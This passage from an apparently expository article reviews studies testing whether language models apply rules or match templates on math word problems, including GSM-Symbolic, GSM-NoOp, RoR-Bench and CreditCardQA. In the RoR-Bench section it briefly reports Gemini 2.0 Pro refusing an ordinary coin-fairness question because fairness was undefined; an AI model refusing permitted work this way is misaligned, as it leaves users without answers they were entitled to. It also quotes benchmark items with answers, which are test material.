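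The change was statistically significant at the usual 5% level for 8 of the 20 models. With 20 tests at that level, about one model would show a significant change by chance even if the variants made no difference. After a standard correction for this, only the drop for phi-2, an early Microsoft model, from 60.0% to 39.7% remained significant.

The other 19 models may still have been affected. All but one of the 20 scored lower on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points. With only 100 originals, a drop of that size is hard to confirm in any one model. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, for example, fell by 6.7 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. The consistent direction suggests that something made the variants harder, but it is weaker evidence than 19 separate experiments would be, because all the models were tested on the same originals. If those happened to be slightly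 easier than their variants, every model would tend to score lower on the variants.

Długosz and colleagues found that the originals were easier in one respect, because their numbers were smaller. They compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the point where the two distributions are furthest apart. The statistic was 0.12, which means that for some cut-off, the share of numbers at or below it is 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed more three-digit answers in the variants but judged that the range of numbers had not grown significantly.

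To allow for this, Długosz and colleagues scored each question on the size of its numbers by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits. The two-card problem contains 1, 3 and 96, so it scores 0 + 0.48 + 1.98 = 2.46. Each extra digit adds about one, so a fee of $960 would raise the score to 3.46. The researchers then added this score to their analysis of the eight models that had shown a significant drop.

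The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer halve when a variant replaces the original, and a ratio of 1 means no change.

| Model | Originals correct | Variants correct | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
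| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 |

After adjusting for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models: Phi-3.5-mini, gemma-2b, gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. That doesn't mean the drop disappeared. For gemma-2b, the odds ratio only rose from 0.42 to 0.49, so larger numbers explain little of its drop. They explain more of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini, whose ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59.

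The two teams' scores also differ considerably. Długosz and colleagues found almost no drop for gemma-7b (48.0% to 47.7%), while the figures from Mirzadeh and colleagues imply a drop of 24 points. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the models or the details of the prompts may have changed. A copying error may also have contributed. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' results table, gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same average on the variants, 25.6%, and the same standard deviation to two decimal places. Several other pairs of models also have matching results, which is very unlikely for models that scored differently on the original problems.

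The re-analysis covers 20 models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters and all from 2024 or earlier. It weakens the case that these models lacked rules, but it can't show whether later models have them.

### What can make an answer change

Długosz and colleagues also looked for causes by giving the eight models four other kinds of prompt. One reworded the solutions to the eight worked examples, and another set out each solution under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two asked the model to write a short computer program, which the researchers ran to get the answer. If a model's drop disappears with one of these prompts, the change in the prompt is a clue to the cause. Five of the eight models had no significant drop with any of the new prompts. The other three still had one with at least one new prompt, and the team concluded that different models fail for different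 reasons.

**Sampling and rounding.** Answers vary from run to run when the temperature is above zero, and they can vary even at zero. Computers round their calculations, and a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last few digits. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the solution may then differ. Researchers also can't control sampling in some models, such as OpenAI's o1 models, whose answers to the same prompt varied when Mirzadeh and colleagues tested them. Such changes belong to the repeat baseline, the variation seen when the same prompt is repeated, and are compatible with every account of how models solve word problems.

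Changing a number or its formatting can change how a model splits it into tokens. A model may have one token for 96 but read 1248 as 124 followed by 8. The 124 then stands for 1,240, which the model has to work out from what comes next. Writing the number as 1,248 may split it differently. Research cited by Długosz and colleagues confirms that the way a model divides numbers into tokens affects how well it handles them. The comma makes no difference to a person doing algebra, so a model whose answer changes with it is not working with the quantity alone. However, it might still have chosen the right formula and misread a number. This sensitivity is therefore evidence about how the model does arithmetic, and is consistent with it using a set of heuristics tied to particular strings of digits, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model chooses a formula.

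Larger numbers can lead to wrong answers because they have more digits to copy and carry and are rarer in training text. Długosz and colleagues print one wrong answer that began with an addition error. In the problem, a child has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and some bouncy balls, 238 toys in all, and the question is how many balls there are. The correct answer is 90. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 was right to start by adding the first three numbers, but it got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and wrote that the problem contained an error.

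If arithmetic errors are the cause, letting a computer do the arithmetic should help, and it did for phi-2. The model solved 39.7% of the variants with the original prompt and 66.6% when it wrote a short program, slightly more than the 63.0% of originals it solved with programs. Its large drop, the only one that remained after the correction, therefore seems to come mostly from arithmetic errors. Many of its programs contained the right relations.

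A small increase in arithmetic errors can cause a visible drop in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. They took this to mean that arithmetic was not the problem. But if each solution contains four equations and a single error spoils it, 95.7% of GSM8K solutions and 93.4% of GSM-Symbolic solutions would be free of arithmetic errors, a difference of 2.3 points. When Długosz and colleagues tested the same model, its total drop in accuracy was 3.4 points.

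Worse results on larger numbers are consistent with interpolation, a collection of heuristics, or rules applied with errors. The wrong answers may help to distinguish these explanations. A model that writes "1,376 / 0.02 = 66,800" for a $1,376 fee has set up the right division but got one digit wrong (the answer is $68,800). An answer blended from similar problems need not resemble the right one.

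A model can also attach a number to the wrong group. In another of the printed examples, 29 engineers and 15 artists attend a conference, a quarter of the people leave, and 27 engineers stay. Of the 33 people who remain, 33 − 27 = 6 are artists. Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly found that 11 people had left, but then subtracted the 27 engineers from those 11 instead of from the 33 who had stayed.

Długosz and colleagues suspect faulty binding in gemma-2b, because its drop in score from the original problems to the variants vanished when the prompt made it list each quantity under "Given". The scores don't support this very well, since the drop vanished mostly because the model did worse on the originals. Compared with the prompt that only reworded the examples, the "Given" prompt raised its score on the variants from 10.9% to 14.5% but lowered its score on the originals from 21% to 12%.

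Any method that uses the quantities has to bind each one to what it describes, so a model that applies a general rule could still make a binding error. The error could also come from a template that fills its blanks in the order the numbers appear. A variant that describes Card B before Card A, with the same numbers and question, would test for such a template. A model that always puts the first rate in the first blank would set up the equation backwards and get −$4,800.

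**The format of the prompt.** Llama-3-8B solved 55% of the original problems with the usual prompt, 21% with reworded examples and 16% with the headings. It often returned nothing. Długosz and colleagues compare this to people doing worse when they attempt two tasks at once, since the model had to follow an unfamiliar layout while solving the problem. Golsefid (2026) reports in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* that Sclar and colleagues found similar sensitivity in other models, where formatting changes alone could move accuracy on a single task by as much as 76 points.

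Format can also affect the grading. The grading program in the re-analysis looks for the words "The final answer is" and, if it doesn't find them, takes the last number in the response. If a model ended its solution with "Spend $4,800, and both cards pay $48", the program would read the answer as 48 and give no credit. Such an error isn't evidence of how the model solved the problem. A real drop in accuracy is more informative, because a rule for comparing cards shouldn't depend on headings. But a model could have such a rule and still fail to use it when an unfamiliar layout makes it write something else.

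**Familiar wording.** A model may do better on the original problems because it has seen them, or close copies, in training. Długosz and colleagues think this most likely explains the results for gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematics. Both did significantly worse on the variants only with the standard prompt, and larger numbers didn't account for the drop. With the headings, gemma-2-9b solved the variants about as well as the originals (71.2% and 72.0%). The standard prompt and the original questions have circulated together for years, so seeing them together may have helped the model recall solutions. The team admits that extreme sensitivity to format could produce the same pattern.

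If a model does worse on altered problems because it is familiar with the originals, that favours the accounts based on retrieval, though the model could still be recalling the problems it knows and working out the rest. Random errors change about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, whereas familiarity with the originals should change more from right to wrong. A test that reports only the overall scores on the original and altered problems doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction.

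Sometimes a rewording changes what the question means. In "When is Card B worth its fee?", the alternative could be Card A or cash. A model that answers $3,200 to that question and $4,800 to "When does Card B beat Card A?" may have understood both.

Test problems can also be ambiguous. In one GSM-Symbolic variant, Liam hires a car for six hours, one of them free. The first paid hour costs $13 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The total is $117 if every later hour costs $26, but $403 if the price doubles each hour. Phi-2 assumed that the price doubles, which is defensible, but it clearly made a mistake when it kept doubling past the forty-fifth hour. A changed answer can count against rule application only after someone has checked that the right answer stayed the same or, where the numbers changed, that the new answer key is correct.

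### Results from newer models

Newer models do much better on GSM-Symbolic. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 of the variants and on their originals. When it wrote out its working in words, the model got 97.9% of the originals right and 96.6% of the variants, a drop of 1.3 points. It solved the original but missed the variant in 18 of the 1,000 pairs, and did the reverse in 5.

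The model's correctness therefore changed in 2.3% of the pairs. If its errors had fallen at random, with the same two overall scores, about 5.4% would have changed. So most of its errors came from problems it got wrong in both versions. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur in only about 1 in 100 studies. But the 1,000 variants come from 100 templates, and a few troublesome templates could produce most of the 18. Kutakh reports no repeat baseline. The variants were also public before the model's training data ended, so it may have seen some of them.

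At least one of the consistent errors may come from a faulty answer key. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long, her flowers grow 12 inches wide, and she has to leave 1.5 feet between plants. She owns 17 flowers and can buy more for $6 each. The answer key gives the cost of filling the bed as $342, which is correct only if there is one plant for every 1.5 feet, ignoring the width of the plants. If each plant takes up a foot and has 1.5 feet between it and the next, 45 fit, so she needs to buy 28 for $168. Haiku 4.5 kept answering about $162. It seems to have divided 111 by 2.5 and rounded down to 44 plants, which is one too few but closer than the key. Kutakh interprets the error as a sign that the model misunderstands the problem, but he also suggests giving such problems to people to find out whether the wording is at fault.

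Kutakh also had Haiku 4.5 write programs, as phi-2 had done, but this didn't help. When it wrote one program per problem, its accuracy fell from 97.2% on the originals to 95.5% on the variants, and 31 answers broke. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The contrast with phi-2 suggests that arithmetic is no longer the main source of errors on problems of this size. The errors are more likely to come from deciding what to calculate, and running a program doesn't correct a wrong decision. For example, the programs often failed on a problem about a man who buys 60 cannolis "and 40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which doesn't make clear whether to count only the cannolis he has just bought.

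In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B), three open models that are newer and larger than most of those in GSM-Symbolic. When they replaced the numbers in GSM8K problems with other small numbers, accuracy dropped by 12.2 to 25.8 percentage points. Accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98% on MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more regular problems.

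A language model wrote these variants in several stages. In one example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The language model first expressed this as a formula, 48 + 48/2. It then proposed replacing 48 and 2 with 30 and 5, and a program calculated the new answer, 30 + 30/5 = 36. Finally, the language model listed which words to replace, and the program replaced them, changing "half as many" to "a fifth as many". Automatic checks discarded some variants, such as those that still contained an old number. Barker and colleagues describe these checks as practical filters that can't guarantee a correct variant.

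Two features of the design could make the drop look larger than it is. First, the team used only problems that GPT-OSS had already answered correctly, so its score could only stay level or fall. Under this selection, the careless rule-applier described earlier would fall from 100% to 95.1% even if the variants were exact copies of the originals, but that is too little to explain a drop of 12 points or more. Second, faulty variants could explain some of the rest, since any question that doesn't match its recalculated answer counts as an error by the model being tested. Longer problems give the language model that produces the variants more chances to make such mistakes, so the better results on the two simpler collections could reflect cleaner variants as well as easier mathematics. Checking by hand the answers that changed from right to wrong would show how much of the drop comes from errors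 by the tested models rather than from faulty variants.

The evidence is more reassuring when only the wording changes. Golsefid altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, at five levels of severity based on how much of the text changed, to produce 4,473 test questions. Three of the seven ways changed only the surface of a problem, through paraphrase, spelling errors or layout, and kept its numbers and answer. The four models tested were OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's small phi4-mini. The stronger models handled all three kinds of surface change well. They did much worse with contradictory instructions and impossible premises, which change more than the wording.

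Golsefid says that a model "collapses" when its accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems. By this definition, a model that starts at 95% could fall to 76% on reworded problems without collapsing. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* by Golikov and colleagues (2026), which Golsefid discusses, is a harsher test that disguises problems with ciphers and reversed text. A model that fails it may be able to solve the problem but not decode it.

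None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and we may learn little more about those models from grade-school problems. When a model already gets 97% right, a few ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys can affect its score as much as any remaining weakness.

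## Tests that add or alter a condition

Changing a name or a number in a problem, as GSM-Symbolic does, doesn't change the solution method, so a model that has memorised the method can still pass. Other tests change the situation the problem describes, either by adding a fact that doesn't affect the answer or by altering a condition so that the usual method gives the wrong answer.

The two-card problem shows why these are different tests. Suppose it also mentions that Card B's fee was $60 last year. The break-even spending is still $4,800, and a model can get it right by putting the current fee into a memorized procedure, "divide the extra fee by the extra rate". A model that uses the irrelevant old fee will answer $3,000.

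If Card A charges the $96 fee and Card B has none, Card B is better at every level of spending, so there is no break-even point. A model that recalls the usual procedure without checking which card has the fee will still answer $4,800. Only this second kind of change directly tests for template matching, because the familiar procedure fails only here.

### Adding a fact that should not matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues made GSM-NoOp, the 2024 companion to GSM-Symbolic, by adding to each problem a remark that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

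All the models from 2024 did worse with such remarks, and most did much worse.

| Model | Without the remark (GSM-Symbolic) | With the remark (GSM-NoOp) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The best-known figure from this test, a drop of up to 65%, comes from Phi-3-mini, which had solved 83.7% of the original GSM8K test. Several models did no better when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant remark, although some weaker models improved a lot. Llama3-8B's score did not change when the prompt instead contained eight solved examples with irrelevant remarks of their own.

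Mirzadeh and colleagues again attributed the error to pattern matching, but the simplest kind of template matching would not produce it. A model that recalled the usual steps for adding up three days' fruit would have ignored the small kiwis and answered 190. A model that answered 185 must have changed those steps in response to the remark about size.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained similar problems in which such a remark did call for subtraction. If so, the models may have recalled the wrong template. A bundle of heuristics could also explain the errors. The team noticed that models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context, as they would if they followed a narrow rule linking that word to that operation.

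### Whether the added facts were really irrelevant

The models may also have interpreted the remarks as hints. A person who mentions that five kiwis were small usually has a reason, and school problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers. A model that subtracts the small kiwis might be interpreting the question as one about full-sized kiwis.

A replication posted online in 2026 tested this explanation. It used the version of GPT-4o that was current when GSM-NoOp came out and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the replicators had Opus 4.6 write a new remark for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, guided by three examples from the original paper. This produced 945 usable questions. The drop in accuracy was almost the same as in 2024.

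The replicators then used another model, GPT-5.5, to classify each of the 945 remarks as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It classified only 117 as irrelevant. On the questions with those remarks, the models scored 0 to 2 percentage points lower than without the remark, and none of these drops was statistically significant. This was true even of GPT-4o, so the improvement came from the choice of questions rather than from two years of progress in AI.

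Some of the rejected remarks could clearly change the answer. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which would lower his total. If many of the original remarks were like this, irrelevant facts mislead models much less easily than the 2024 scores suggested.

We can't tell how many were, because the original questions have not been published. In one printed example, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 at today's prices. The question asks what he should pay now and adds that prices were 10% cheaper last year. The model o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is wrong on any sensible reading. Another example is less clear. A customer buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, and the question asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended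 answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini answered $39, the difference in cost between the loaves and muffins the customer keeps. The word "if" suggests that the donation should count.

The audit may also have removed too much. It rejected 88% of the questions, including one with the remark that the items "were on sale for €12 each" last month. Most people would ignore last month's price when working out what something costs now. GPT-5.5 is a language model, and it might call a remark ambiguous for the same reason that other models wrongly use it. In that case, the audit would have removed the questions most likely to expose the weakness. Human judges could check this.

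A second audit, by Opus 4.6, accepted 36% of the remarks, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%. Agreement between the two auditors was poor, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but much of the disagreement may come from GPT-5.5 being stricter. If kappa was calculated on the choice between accepting and rejecting each remark, these figures imply that Opus 4.6 also accepted almost nine in ten of the remarks that GPT-5.5 accepted. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either audit.

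With 117 questions and an accuracy of around 95%, chance could move a score by about four points either way. The replication therefore can't rule out a small weakness, but it is hard to reconcile with a 30-point drop caused by remarks everyone would agree are irrelevant. The 2024 results are much better evidence that models tend to use everything in a problem than that they can't reason about it.

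A model could learn from examples to treat a remark as a hint. If nearly every number in its training problems mattered, training would favor using any number that appears in a new problem. A pupil who knows the rules of arithmetic could pick up the same habit from textbooks, so the habit doesn't show how the model does the rest of the problem.

### Adding conditions that do matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues also created variants with added conditions that change the calculation. These variants support the idea that some models treated every statement as relevant. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes, so a 60-minute call costs $31. Adding a further cut to $0.30 after 25 minutes lowers the cost to $24. If there is also a 25% discount on bills over $10, the call costs $18.

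OpenAI's o1-preview scored slightly higher on problems with one (95.4%) or two (94.0%) extra relevant conditions than on the standard variants. It lost 15 points when the extra statement was meant to be irrelevant, so it seems to have had trouble deciding which statements to use.

Smaller models also had trouble with the real conditions. Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one more condition and to 41.8% with two. The first condition reduced the number of correct answers by 14%, and the second reduced the remainder by 39%. These reductions would have been about equal if each condition had added the same risk of error.

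Mirzadeh and colleagues see this accelerating decline as further evidence of pattern matching. Template matching predicts it, because rarer combinations of conditions are less likely to fit a familiar template. But the second condition may also be harder than the first. The phone discount, for example, depends on the whole bill, so the solver must calculate the rest of the bill correctly before applying it. The researchers also point out that adding a clause doesn't always add exactly one step.

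### Altering a condition so that the old method fails

To test template matching more directly, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected simple problems that models usually solve and changed a few words in each so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one original problem, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for 8 hours on a river flowing at 3 km/h. It covers 18 × 8 = 144 km, and the return trip at 12 km/h takes 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat drifts downstream for 8 hours, so it covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km and the return trip takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 still answered 12 hours.

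The test, called RoR-Bench, is in Chinese and has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of problems about images. Seventeen people collected classic puzzles from the internet and altered them. Each altered problem had to keep the wording as close as possible to the original, have only one reasonable answer, and need a completely different solution. Changing only the numbers was not allowed. Six moderators checked the results.

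Yan and colleagues gave the text problems to 23 models, all from early 2025 or earlier. Each model attempted every problem five times, and GPT-4o checked the answers against the answer key. On average, accuracy was 52 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. The drop was more than 60 points for some of the best models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high.

The models may have been treating the changes as typing errors and answering a corrected version of the problem. To test this, the team added a warning that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow its literal wording. The table shows accuracy with and without this warning.

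| Model | Original | Original with warning | Altered | Altered with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 86.1% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 86.2% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.0% | 87.1% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 44.4% | 20.9% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 79.0% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

The warning helped most models a little, so some of the failures probably came from attempts to correct supposed typing errors. But even with the warning, the models scored an average of 47 points lower on the altered problems than they had on the originals without it. The warning also made Gemini 2.0 Pro much worse at the originals. On one that asked whether a coin game was fair, it refused to answer because the problem didn't define fairness.

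Random slips can't explain the results either, because DeepSeek-R1 failed all five attempts on about 65% of the altered problems, and o1 failed all five on about 57%. Writing a long chain of thought before answering didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 25.1% on the altered problems with it and 26.8% without.

But the altered problems may be inherently harder. Thirty-two of the text problems have no solution, and models were especially bad at identifying them as unsolvable. On these, o1 scored 13.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.1%. Leaving them out raises their scores on the altered problems to about 34% and 28%, still far below their scores on the originals. Some drop is also likely because the originals were chosen from problems that models already solved well, but this is unlikely to explain a drop of 50 points.

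Some of the image problems show more directly how recognising a familiar problem can cause an error. Many of the pictures are famous optical illusions, with a question altered so that the standard explanation no longer answers it. GPT-4.5 got 91.2% of the original problems right but only 17.9% of the altered ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 63.2% of the originals and 38.2% of the altered ones. Yan and colleagues found that the OpenAI models with the biggest drops were much more likely to identify the well-known illusion in their answers than the Claude models, which usually didn't.

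*MATH-Perturb* (2025) applies the same idea to more advanced mathematics, making two versions of each of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection more difficult than GSM8K. The original method solves the "simple" version but not the "hard" one, even though the hard version's wording is similar to the original. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) points out that the hard versions are also somewhat more complex, so a lower score on them could reflect difficulty as well as reliance on the old method. The simple versions show how much accuracy falls when the text changes but the method doesn't, a comparison that RoR-Bench lacks.

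According to Yan and colleagues, RoR-Bench shows a larger gap between original and altered problems than *MATH-Perturb* does, although its problems require less mathematical knowledge. That fits template matching, since classic puzzles appear many times on the web in nearly the same words. But the RoR-Bench scores come from models that are well over a year old, so we can't infer from them how often a model from late 2026 would make the same mistake.

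### Conditions in real credit-card agreements

Real credit-card agreements contain many conditions that make a familiar rule fail. In one agreement, the minimum monthly payment is 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater, or the whole balance if that is under $15. Taking 2% gives the correct payment of $20 on a $1,000 balance, but on a $400 balance it gives $8 instead of $15. The 2% rule fails for every balance below $750, even though the arithmetic is no harder.

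CreditCardQA, the question set that Hiray and colleagues built from 27 agreements, contains many such conditions. GPT-OSS-120B missed conditions in many of the 50 wrong answers described earlier, and in nine it added unnecessary steps. For example, it might apply a penalty interest rate when nothing in the question had triggered it.

Hiray and colleagues also analysed what made questions difficult for GPT-OSS-120B across the dataset. Comparisons, such as choosing the greater of two fees, had the largest effect, cutting the odds of a correct answer by about 74%, other things being equal. If the model had an 80% chance of correctly answering a question without a comparison, its chance on a similar question with one would be about 51%.

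Each additional step in the solution raised the odds of a correct answer by about 39%. If the model applied rules and made occasional mistakes, additional steps should have lowered the odds. Hiray and colleagues suggest that questions with more steps often force the model to apply the agreement's conditions explicitly. A short question about a fee may look like an ordinary percentage problem, so the model may solve it as one. Template matching is a plausible explanation for this, but the analysis doesn't test it.

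Accuracy also varied with whether a question was in the first or third person. There were 492 first-person questions, such as "How much will I owe?", and 1,308 that described someone else. Third-person wording was associated with 42% lower odds of a correct answer, equivalent to a fall from 80% to about 70%. Hiray and colleagues think first-person questions work better because they resemble the requests used in fine-tuning. A rule for calculating interest should not depend on whose interest it is. But because the two groups are so unequal in size, the analysis mostly compares different questions after adjusting for their features. Asking every question both ways would be a better test.

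Each model answered once by reasoning in words and once by writing a program. When answers could be off by up to 5%, writing programs raised all 11 models' scores, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. With a 0.2% margin, it raised ten models' scores but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 70.0% to 68.9%.

GPT-OSS-120B's gain from writing programs is consistent with arithmetic causing few of its errors. With the 5% margin, it got 23.1% of the questions wrong when reasoning in words. If 14% of those errors involved calculation, as in the 50 answers examined, perfect calculation could have added about 3 points at most, and writing programs added 2.3. Llama 3.3 gained 6.2 points, perhaps because it makes more calculation errors, or because naming each quantity in a program helps it keep track of the conditions. The error count covers only GPT-OSS-120B, so it doesn't help decide between these explanations.

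The 5% margin can also hide a missed condition. In one question, a cardholder wants to withdraw cash and repay it in 15 days with $200 from a paycheck. The yearly interest rate is 29.24%, and the agreement adds a 5% fee that the question doesn't mention. The most the cardholder can withdraw is

200 / (1.05 × 1.012) ≈ 188

dollars. A model that forgets the interest gets $190.48, which counts as correct with the 5% margin but not with the 0.2% margin. A model that forgets the fee gets $197.63, which misses the 5% margin by only 23 cents.

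In a 2025 workshop version of the study, Hiray and colleagues reached a different conclusion about programs. Using more than 4,300 questions, they found that programs let models give a usable answer more often but made them less accurate. The 2026 version has fewer questions and may also have used different models or treated missing answers differently. The treatment of missing answers matters because a model that starts answering hard questions it used to leave unanswered can solve more questions overall but be less accurate on those it answers. Without a comparison on the same questions and models, the reversal is a reason not to read much into a gain of a few points.

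### Recall, careless reading or a reasonable guess

A model can miss a condition for different reasons and still give the same wrong answer. One that answers 12 hours to the drifting-boat problem may have recalled the classic solution without using the new condition, overlooked the word "drifting" through careless reading, or assumed that the writer used it loosely.

The RoR-Bench warning helps test the last of these. If o1 had understood the altered problems and was only correcting supposed mistakes, a clear instruction to follow the literal wording should have fixed most of its errors. The warning raised its score only from 29.9% to 41.0%. Adding the original problem and its solution as an example raised the score to 49.4%. Drawing attention to the wording therefore helped o1 solve some of the altered problems, but it still missed about half of them.

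Sometimes a model's guess about what the user meant is reasonable. In one RoR-Bench problem, two cars start in different cities and drive away from each other, and the task is to work out when they will meet. The correct answer is that they never will. The English translation has the cars travelling "in the opposite directions", which, as noted in GPT-4.5's response, also describes two cars heading towards each other. A model that calculates a meeting time for the English version may have used the interpretation in which the question makes sense.

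Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *RealFin* that real financial problems rely on assumptions people don't state. Their test removes an essential premise from exam-style finance questions, keeps the wording natural, and checks whether a model detects that the question no longer has a definite answer. The two-card problem would have no definite answer if Card A's rate were left out. A model could assume that Card A pays nothing and answer $3,200, and this might be helpful if the reply stated the assumption. Otherwise, the user couldn't tell whether the model had made a sensible guess or overlooked the missing rate.

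Careless reading is harder to separate from recall, partly because someone who recognises a familiar puzzle may stop reading closely. In the boat problem, o1's visible summary of its thinking gave the trip from A to B as 8 hours but left out that the boat had drifted. o1 then used the standard solution. It detected the difference when the problem used both "floating" and "drifting", but not when it used just one of those words. It could evidently work out what happens to a drifting boat, but it needed a stronger cue to do so.

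When a document is long, a model may be given only excerpts, which can leave out a condition. Hiray and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on 140 questions, giving it either the full agreement or only the excerpts that a search program ranked as most relevant. With the 5% margin, its accuracy was 85.5% with the full agreement and 80.1% with the excerpts. The gap arose mainly because the excerpts sometimes left out an exception, and even a solver that applied every rule perfectly would get those questions wrong.

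Putting the same condition into a problem that doesn't resemble a classic could help separate recall from careless reading. Suppose a model correctly works out how far an unpowered raft drifts in 8 hours and how long a motorboat would take to tow it back, but fails when the same facts appear in the wording of the famous boat puzzle. General carelessness would affect both versions, so the familiar wording would be the likely cause. If the model fails both, it may generally fail to account for what "drifting" implies.

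## Training experiments that withhold similar examples

Someone who tests a finished model on problems about rafts and motorboats usually can't tell which river problems were in its training data. Researchers can control this by training a model themselves. They choose test problems, remove the most similar problems from the training data, train on the rest and see whether the model can still solve the test problems. A model that learns a general rule from the remaining examples should do about as well as one trained on all the data. If its accuracy is much lower, success depended on the missing examples. This is the most direct way to test the competing accounts, because the researchers change how many similar examples the model is trained on and keep the test problems the same.

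For the two-card problem, one could train a model on thousands of card pairs with extra fees from $20 to $200 and rate gaps from 0.5 to 4 points, but leave out every pair with both an extra fee of $80 to $110 and a rate gap of 1.5 to 2.5 points. Card A and Card B, with an extra fee of $96 and a rate gap of 2 points, would then fall near the middle of the excluded ranges.

### A hole in the training data

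Hu and colleagues did this in 2024 with simpler problems. They mainly used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and fine-tuned it separately on five tasks. Three were kinds of addition: ordinary sums of numbers from 0 to 99, sums in base 9, and sums on a clock with 113 hours. The fourth was to calculate a + 2b + 3 for two given numbers. The fifth was a word problem about a farm with chickens and rabbits, which gives the number of heads and legs and asks how many there are of each animal. For 50 heads and 140 legs, the number of rabbits is

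(140 − 2 × 50) / 2 = 20

and the other 30 animals are chickens. Like the two-card problem, this comes down to a pair of linear relations.

When the team trained GPT-2 on a random 70% of the examples in a task, it got all the others right. For addition, they then arranged the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in a grid of 10,000 cells, removed the square of 441 cells in which both numbers are from 40 to 60, and trained GPT-2 on the rest. Although it had more training examples than before, GPT-2 failed on sums in the middle of the square. It still solved those near the edges. The same pattern appeared in all five tasks.

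GPT-2's accuracy depended on the size of the square. In a square with sides of length 20, like this one, the sum 50 + 50 is 11 steps from the nearest training example. With sides of length 10, it is only 6 steps away, and GPT-2 got every sum in the smaller square right. Moving the square didn't eliminate the errors, and neither did extending the numbers up to 500 with a proportionally larger square or repeating some training examples to keep every digit equally common.

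These results are hard to reconcile with rule application, since the rules that solve 39 + 50 also solve 50 + 50. They don't fit the simplest kind of interpolation either. A straight line between 39 + 50 = 89 and 61 + 50 = 111 gives 100 at the midpoint, so a model that accurately blended neighbouring sums would have answered the withheld ones correctly. GPT-2 may interpolate less precisely as the distance from its training examples grows, or it may use many narrow rules that stop working a few steps from the examples it learned them from.

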